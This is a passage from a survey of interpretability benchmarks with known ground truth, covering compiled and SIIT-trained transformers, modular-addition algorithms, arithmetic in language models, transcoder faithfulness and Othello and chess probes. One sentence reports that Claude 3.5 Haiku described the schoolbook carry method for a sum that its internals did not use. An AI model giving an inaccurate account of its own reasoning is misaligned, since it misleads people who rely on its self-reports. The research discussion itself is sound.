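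Lindner and colleagues accept most of this. They call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar" and warn that a method might pass by exploiting the tidy layout. They add that a good method could fail if it relies on something that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

*Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* also tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. It froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions while preserving every layer's output. The running-fraction model went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. Some variables it didn't need, such as whether the token is "a", disappeared, and others ended up in superposition. A sorting model still sorted almost perfectly after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only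 about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled version stored each token's target position as a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single number. Even this light training changed how the network represented a variable, so the compiler's record of the representations was no longer exact.

### Training a network to keep its circuit

Rohan Gupta and three colleagues released the benchmark InterpBench in 2024 in an effort to make models with realistic weights whose underlying programs are still known. Each model starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, but the training forces it to follow a chosen program.

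The method builds on *interchange intervention training* (IIT). The researcher first assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. Each training step then uses two inputs, a base and a source. The program runs on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it would have on the source. The network also runs on the base input, with the matching component's activation replaced by its activation on the source. Training reduces the difference between the two outputs.

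For example, one InterpBench program subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets. On the base input "(()(", it outputs 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. On the source input "))))", it outputs 0 − 1 = −1. If we run the program on the base but take the fraction of closing brackets from the source, the output becomes 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, which neither input produces alone. A network can't get this right by learning only the correct answers to ordinary inputs. The component assigned to closing brackets has to carry that fraction, and later components have to use it.

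IIT places no such demands on the rest of the network, so components outside the intended circuit can still affect the output. Gupta's team found that they often did. *Strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It replaces the activation of an outside component with the one from the source input, and requires the output to stay correct for the base. The full loss has three terms:

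L = w₁·L(IIT) + w₂·L(strict) + w₃·L(behaviour).

L(IIT) compares the network with the program after the same variable has changed in both. L(strict) compares the network's output with the correct answer after a change to an outside component. L(behaviour) is the ordinary training loss, with no interventions. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each loss counts. In a small test on four tasks, halving w₂ relative to the others worked best.

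Gupta's team trained the 16 main models with a separate step for each of the three terms, and the strict term changed one outside component at a time. For the models they added later, they summed the terms and gave each outside component a 50% chance of being changed at each step. This discourages backup behaviour, in which one outside component takes over when another is disturbed.

### The contents and realism of InterpBench

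The current version has 86 models. Sixteen main ones run Tracr programs for tasks such as computing a running fraction, detecting spam keywords and removing repeated tokens. Another performs indirect object identification (IOI), working out who receives something. For example, it completes "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the bread to" with "Anna". The other 69 were added later, and 59 of them are based on programs from a separate collection, TracrBench. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes its own SIIT model of IOI.

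To check the circuits, Gupta's team replaced each component's activation with one from another input and measured how often the output changed. In the 16 main models, replacing a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The largest effect was in the running-fraction model, where replacing one such component changed the output 9% of the time. Most components inside the circuits had large effects, but in the model that copies its input, at least one had no measurable effect.

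The SIIT model's weights do look much more natural than the Tracr model's. For the running fraction, Gupta's team compared a histogram of each model's weights with that of a network trained normally on the same task. The divergence between the histograms, which would be 0 if they were identical, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shuffling all the weights of a trained network would destroy what it had learned without changing its histogram.

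Gupta's team also compared how the networks respond to circuit discovery. They ran ACDC at many thresholds on Tracr, SIIT and normally trained networks, replaced every component that ACDC rejected with its average activation, and measured each network's accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the SIIT networks correlated with that of the normal ones at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr, averaged over five tasks. Plain IIT networks were slightly closer to the normal ones than SIIT networks on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta's team consider these differences too small to support firm claims, but their direction is consistent with the strict penalty making networks somewhat less realistic.

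### Which methods did best

Gupta's team tested five methods on the 16 main models, including two that were new to this kind of comparison. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, and EAP-IG smooths those estimates by averaging gradients over several points. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen plain EAP score about 91% of the time, and higher than an ordinary SP score 74% of the time. It is higher than a score from the version of SP that evaluates edges only 54% of the time, which hardly supports the team's conclusion that ACDC is "substantially better" than both versions of SP.

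More recent methods have done about as well as the best of these. CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), made the same number of errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models and differed by at most one edge on the other five. Missed edges, the more serious kind of error in a safety audit, accounted for 72 to 81% of the errors made by CircuitLasso, EAP-IG and EAP.

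In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise circuit edges, using InterpBench's answer keys as labels. On 16 models kept out of training, it reached a median AUC of 0.946. Another method, which they adapted from research on graph networks, reached 0.950 without using the answer keys. To get more training examples, they ran SIIT on 30 further programs, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their checks, which suggests that it is still difficult to force a network to follow a program, even one a few lines long.

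All these scores measure how well a method locates a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench with labels and descriptions of what each component does. The RASP code makes these annotations possible, and researchers can use them to check an AI agent's explanation of a circuit as well as where the agent locates it.

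### Are the circuits natural, and are they the only ones?

Forcing a transformer to implement a known program may produce circuits that ordinary training never would. Some evidence suggests that transformers can learn RASP solutions, however. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer on a counting task while also pushing its attention patterns towards those of their RASP program, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns close to the intended ones. They report that transformers trained only on a task occasionally find the RASP solution too. Other solutions may still be common, and the compressed sorting model departed from its program even under much tighter constraints.

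SIIT could also distort the rankings. Gupta's team found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. They suggest that this explains the weak results of SP and EAP, which both depend on gradients. If so, EAP came last partly because of how the models were trained. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that on GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model, EAP did much worse than ACDC on IOI but better with very small circuits on a task about comparing years.

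This weakens an argument Gupta's team make for the benchmark. They describe it as a worst-case test, reasoning that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't succeed in a large model with thousands. The argument is convincing for failures caused by the problem's difficulty, as with the OR gate, but it doesn't cover failures caused by unusual gradients, which a normally trained model might not have.

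Other circuits may also exist alongside the intended one. Méloux and colleagues found that a single fixed algorithm can match several different parts of the activation space in the same small network. InterpBench's results suggest that its circuits are not always self-sufficient. When Gupta's team replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average activations at once, accuracy on the 14 main classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100%. The running-fraction model, whose outputs should lie between 0 and 1, never came within 0.05 of its original output and came within 0.25 only 84% of the time.

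Gupta's team blame the intervention itself, since replacing so many activations can put a network into a state it never encounters in normal use. They may be right, but these 16 models were trained with the version of SIIT that disturbed one outside component at a time, and two components that compensate for each other would pass that test. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is correct. Repeating the measurement on the 69 newer models would help, because their training disturbed many components at once.

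SIIT's ground truth is also less detailed than Tracr's. SIIT fixes which attention head carries a variable, but not which direction represents the variable or how the head splits the computation between where it attends and what it copies. Gupta's team left SAEs out of their tests, partly because such small models have few features to find.

In an online discussion, a researcher who worked on InterpBench cited the microprocessor study as a reason to test interpretability methods on systems with known answers. Zach Furman agreed that such tests are valuable, but argued that they can't work like ordinary AI benchmarks. Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, and if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they must worry whether the training or the algorithm is realistic. He therefore warned against simply trying to "make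 number go up" on InterpBench, as developers do on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The warning seems especially relevant to methods that are trained on the known circuits. SIIT trains components outside the circuit to have no influence, and a network trained on many such models could learn to detect traces of that training rather than what circuits in general have in common. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind. Testing their network on a model whose known circuit formed without SIIT would be more informative than another gain in AUC.

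## Arithmetic and logic tasks that several algorithms can solve

Small networks learn arithmetic through ordinary training, so their circuits may be more natural than those of compiled and SIIT models. But their ground truth is less complete, because we know the correct output for every input but have to work out the algorithm from the network itself.

### Addition on a circle

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at some limit p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 7, adding 3 and 5 gives 1, because 8 is 1 more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They did this to study *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Their network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible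 pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could solve the others.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The network then finds the position of a + b using two identities from school trigonometry:

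cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). A cosine is largest at zero and at every full turn, so the score peaks when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p.

Take a = 3, b = 5, p = 7 and k = 1. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The number 5 sits at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The scores are:

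| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With p = 113, a single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all give the right answer a score of 1 but give high scores to different wrong answers. If the network weighted them equally, the right answer would total 5 and the number just above it about −2.

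### The evidence for the algorithm

Some of the evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies are strong in the vectors for the input numbers. Later parts of the network use five of those six. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

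Ablations provided causal evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The network's accurate predictions apparently depended almost entirely on the five frequencies.

The account was weakest in explaining the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed that its neurons contain the cosine and sine of the sum, but not how the neurons compute them. The identities require multiplication, and a ReLU neuron cannot directly multiply two inputs. A network could therefore compute the position of the sum from the two input positions in another way.

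### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a route. They called the algorithm above the *clock*, and described an alternative, the *pizza*, in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. A pizza network averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line that runs through the centre halfway between the two angles. This line determines the sum, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. The pizza's score for an answer c is

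|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, these pairs all add up to 1:

| Inputs | 4 and 4 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score for the answer 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza score for the answer 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms select 1 every time, but the pizza algorithm does so by only a small margin when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet.

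Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with *distance irrelevance*, which is near 0 if the distance between the inputs determines the correct answer's score and near 1 if the distance has no effect. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. A second measure compares how the output responds to small changes in each input's vector. The responses should be the same in a pizza network, because only the average of the two vectors matters. The responses' average cosine similarity was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

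The two networks differed mainly in their attention. The pizza network gave every position the same fixed attention, while the clock network learned where to attend. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the mix of the two kinds of attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from one algorithm to the other, even though all reached 100% accuracy on new pairs. So even the full table of 3,481 correct answers isn't enough to identify which algorithm a network uses.

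Networks could also learn algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular input vectors. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work.

A formula can also fit fairly well and still be wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, but the clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial scores generated from the pizza formula, where the clock formula explained 81%. Someone who tried only the clock formula might have taken such a fit as decent support for it. Comparing the two formulas is more informative. Adding pizza terms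 to the clock formula raised the explained variance by 0.19 for the artificial scores, but by no more than 0.0012 for any of the trained networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.

### How the neurons do it

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the missing MLP step, at least for pizza networks. The midpoint's direction, s, is half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double it. One ReLU neuron can't do this accurately, but many can do it together. Each neuron has a preferred direction, fires more strongly the closer s is to it, and favours answers at about twice that angle. If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the neurons' combined output approximates an integral:

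∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − 2πkc/p),

where φ runs once around the circle. Since 2s is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the familiar cosine score. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. In the trained network, the neurons' output angles were almost exactly twice their input angles, as the formula requires, and the account also held for another 150 transformers.

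Yip and colleagues then used the formula to calculate a limit on the MLP's error for all inputs, without running the network on each one. This is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the neurons would be unlikely to give a useful limit. They also explained why the overall outputs of pizza networks can look more like the clock formula. The networks have a second set of frequencies, each twice a main frequency, which helps with the nearly opposite inputs that the main frequencies handle badly. A researcher who looked only at the final scores could therefore mistake a pizza network for a clock network.

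### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the possible answers, though only approximately, and combining several makes one answer stand out. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows roughly with the logarithm of p, and their trained networks followed this pattern. They accept that the details of clocks and pizzas may differ, much as two programs can run the same search using different data structures.

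In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that ordinary training doesn't produce clocks at all. They downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, one frequency at a time. In both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks with the two kinds of attention were also almost indistinguishable on this measure.

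This is strong evidence about the first step, especially since it comes from the same networks that started the debate. But the original tests measured outputs and gradients, and the two networks differ greatly on both. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* look even more like clocks, with distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, although the extra frequencies that Yip and colleagues found might produce the same flat pattern in a pizza network. Clock and pizza networks may share their first step and differ in how they correct its weaknesses. Whether that makes them one algorithm or two depends on the purpose of the explanation. An abstract explanation is enough to predict that a network adds correctly, but we need a detailed one to predict which sums it is most likely to get wrong after some damage.

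Modular multiplication shows how the analyst's choice of coordinates can hide an algorithm. Earlier work found that networks trained on this task used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the wrong version of the Fourier transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Listing the numbers in order of their exponents therefore turns multiplication into addition. An analysis based on that order found a few clear frequencies and tidy groups of neurons in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113.

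### How language models add

Large language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number by its position on four circles and a line, a combined shape they call a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so all numbers ending in 7 are at the same point on the circle with period 10.

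The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by patching activations. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with a different number's position on the helix, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's real activation. The helix therefore contains most of what the model needs for addition, though on three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did less well than a simpler statistical summary.

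Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. However, they couldn't isolate the multiplication that defines the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also starts with circles for the inputs and ends with a circle for the sum, so finding these circles doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. They acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

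Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, with particular neurons applying narrow rules. For example, one neuron might favour even answers and another answers between 150 and 180. Together the rules usually pick out the right number, though none is enough alone.

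*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper used *attribution graphs*, which trace how transcoder latents influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum's rough size, while a parallel path used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Combining them gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed no sign of that method, so a model's description of its own arithmetic is unreliable as ground truth.

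These accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Ends in 5" is a position on the circle with period 10, and "around 95" is a position on the circle with period 100. If we score each answer by adding the cosines of its angular distance from 95 on the two circles, 95 gets 2, while 94 and 85 both get about 1.81. This is trigonometry when described by frequency, but it can look like a list of rules about last digits and ranges when described neuron by neuron. The remaining disagreement is whether a general procedure produces the position of the sum or many partial rules happen to cover most cases. GPT-J got about 80% of the sums right, which seems compatible with either view. The attribution graphs can't settle the question, partly because they come from a different model and partly because a transcoder may split a smooth circle into many latents.

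*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though language models arrange the months in one. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Patching in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, tended to produce February.

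Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, handled addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fell into groups, each handling one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This supports the trigonometric account and explains why a study of single neurons would find specialised rules. But the frequencies may not fully explain how the model adds, because Feucht and colleagues had to amplify them tenfold to steer its answers reliably.

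Patching also helped to locate errors. Among month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patched activation still gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model probably made its mistake when converting the number into a month. Probes easily find the circle of months at the word "August", but they don't find one where the model does the addition. A researcher who inferred the algorithm from the circle would have been wrong about how the model adds.

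### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Anthropic's graphs depend on transcoders, which can match a component's outputs without computing them in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The component takes a list of numbers and replaces each one with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, in which the first three numbers were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder developed a latent that fired on this list and produced all three 1s at once, a mechanism the component doesn't have. It memorised the list because training rewards sparsity, and the memorised answer needs one active latent instead of three. Memorisation increased with repetition and with the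 pressure for sparsity.

A small change to the input exposes the difference. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the component's first output also rises to 1.1 and the other two stay at 1. The memorised latent responds to the list as a whole, so it raises all three outputs. In a real language model, it would be harder to tell what had happened, because models do memorise some repeated text. A latent that fires on a famous quotation might reflect memorisation by the model or only by the transcoder.

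Olah suggests training transcoders to match the component's *Jacobian*, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, this removed the memorised latent, though some related latents remained slightly wrong. This method may be harder to apply well to a real model. A transcoder can artificially improve its match to the Jacobian by using latents with large weights but very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are so weakly active that they add little to the sparsity penalty. If the model has superposition, its true Jacobian will also include interference that a good explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

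He also points out that a transcoder can diverge from the real network only to a limited extent, because it has to match the network after every layer. *Cross-layer transcoders*, the kind Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, are less constrained. Their latents read the input to one layer's MLP and can write to the output of that MLP and of every later one, so training can push them to skip steps. Suppose that layer 1 of a network detects "A and B", and layer 2 reads this result and triggers an alarm. Separate transcoders for the two layers would need two active latents. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one, because its "A and B" latent can write the outputs of both layers. Training favours the version without the second step because it uses fewer active latents.

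The two versions agree on every ordinary input but differ under intervention. If we erase "A and B" between the layers, the real network's alarm won't go off, but the cross-layer transcoder predicts that it will. Skipping a step makes the graph easier to read and does little harm if the later layer only amplifies an earlier result. It is more harmful when someone wants to know whether a model reasons in stages or where to interrupt it.

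### When several circuits fit

Unfaithful transcoders give a wrong account of a network that has a right one. The tiny XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, in which dozens of sub-networks each computed XOR, raise the further problem that several accounts may pass the same tests. Two hand-made formulas show how this can happen. For bits A and B, both of these compute XOR:

- F = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)
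- G = ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

Two algorithms, F and G, both compute the XOR of two bits. F checks whether either bit is larger than the other. G counts the bits that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. A network could compute both, average them, and answer 1 if the result is above 0.25. Deleting either half would leave all four answers correct. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could therefore return F or G, depending on where it starts, and either result would be incomplete. The same kind of redundancy caused ACDC's failure on the OR gate.

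Testing more inputs helps only a little. If A and B are both 0.5, F gives 0, G gives 1, and the full network's average is 0.5. This shows that F and G are different, but neither matches the full network. XOR also has no correct answer for an input of 0.5, and training only on bits would leave the network's behaviour there largely to chance. Looking inside the network is more useful because it shows that both halves are active on ordinary inputs.

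Even a single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. ReLU(A + B) equals the number of input bits that are 1, so the neuron represents "at least one" if we count values above 0.5 as "on", and "both" if we set the cut-off at 1.5. Anyone describing the neuron as a logic gate has to choose a cut-off, because the network doesn't contain one. Some of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted may therefore be different descriptions of the same computation, while others, like F and G, involve different parts of the network.

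Trained networks have partial redundancy too. In the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, accuracy on the sums was 33% with one circle alone and 91% with three together. A circuit-discovery method would be more informative if it also reported how many other circuits passed the same test.

### Circuit tracing on a partly known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on the language model GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 latents, used the 1711 sentence to select the most influential latents, and measured how each affected the possible answers for about 100 starting years.

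Many of the latents promoted later years, so the method found relevant parts of the mechanism without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the match was only partial. The latent with the strongest influence on the answer "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, so it was more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. One fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, which is usually the wrong direction. Others had no clear counterpart in the original study, including one that promoted even years after odd ones and also fired on the "and" in "pros and cons".

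The texts on which latents fired most strongly were sometimes misleading. The latent that favoured large numbers fired before the later years in passages full of dates, even before one written in Roman numerals, so it appeared to compare numbers, but its measured effect on the answers showed little sign of a comparison. Someone who labelled latents from their top examples, as researchers often do, would have overestimated how well the transcoder had captured the mechanism.

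Goodfire suggests two reasons for the mismatch. Choosing latents from a single sentence could favour those specific to the year 1711, and measuring each latent separately doesn't show how they work together. The transcoder might also have broken a general comparison into many narrow cases, as in Olah's example. Or the original account could be incomplete, since it came from people analysing GPT-2, not from a program someone had written. Repeating the experiment with latents chosen across many starting years would test the first explanation. Ablating groups of latents, and checking whether GPT-2 itself changes as the graph predicts, would help test the others.

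## Board-game models and the known state of the board

Unlike the arithmetic tasks, board games have a hidden state that changes with every move and that a short program can track exactly. The model receives a list of moves but not the board position. Researchers can replay the moves to work out what is on each square, then check whether the model's activations contain the same information.

### A model that sees only moves

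Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour, so a square can change colour many times in a game.

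Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move encoded as one of 60 tokens. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on unseen games was 0.02%.

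They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, so the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board state. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this concern because that network's activations also carry traces of the moves.

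Editing the model's representation of the board gave better evidence. Li and colleagues chose a disc to flip and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as the new colour. They repeated this in five layers, because later layers tended to undo a single edit. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted as errors the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in legal play, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that had only memorised sequences of moves would be unlikely to get those boards right.

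### The wrong coordinates

Because the linear probes did badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had done badly because of how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same model to predict whether each square was empty, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes that predicted black, white or empty.

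The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | Black | White |
| "Yours" | White | Black |

A square's colour is again an XOR, this time of whose piece it holds and whose turn it is. It equals the product s × p, where s is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", p is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and the result is 1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations contain s and p as separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A linear probe can still separate empty squares from full ones, but it does no better than chance on colour. It would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on about half of the rest, or 76% in total, close to what the linear probes achieved. The nonlinear probes could multiply s by p themselves, so the survey's warning was right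 about this last step.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the gradient method. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" labels.

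The labels described the board correctly in both experiments, but the original ones produced a false negative. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on what we choose to measure. For example, a neuron whose activation is the square of a distance represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. In Othello, the nonlinear probe's success suggested that the linear probe had missed something, and there was an obvious alternative set of labels to try. Someone who fails to find a vaguer concept in a language model may not know which other labels would have worked.

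High probe accuracy can also mislead, because some of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the model tracks the flips. By this standard, the evidence for an internal board was still strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that these labels also work for models trained on several variants of Othello at once, although the probes are somewhat less accurate than on models trained on a single game.

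### Scoring SAEs against a real board

Probes need someone to supply the right labels, whereas an SAE might find the squares without labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested this on Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer.

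Their targets were about a thousand yes-or-no properties of the board: 768 for chess pieces (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares), 128 for Othello discs (two kinds on 64 squares), and about 140 for chess rules and tactics, such as whether a piece is pinned. They used only activations from just before white's move, when "mine" always means white, so the choice between the two sets of labels made no difference.

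*Coverage* measures how well single latents match single properties. A latent counts as "on" when its activation is above some fraction t of its maximum. If F1(i, t, g) is the score of latent i at threshold t as a detector of property g, then

coverage = average over all g of [the highest F1(i, t, g) for any i and t].

*Board reconstruction* measures how well the state of the board can be recovered from all the latents together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent listed as detecting it was active. They then calculated F1 for each predicted board, ignoring empty squares, and averaged the scores.

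An SAE can do much better on reconstruction than on coverage. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions. Three latents each fire on a different 30 of these positions, because each requires both the knight and some other piece, such as a pawn on e4. None fires when the knight is absent. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. Together, the three have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95.

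The real SAEs showed the same pattern:

| | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

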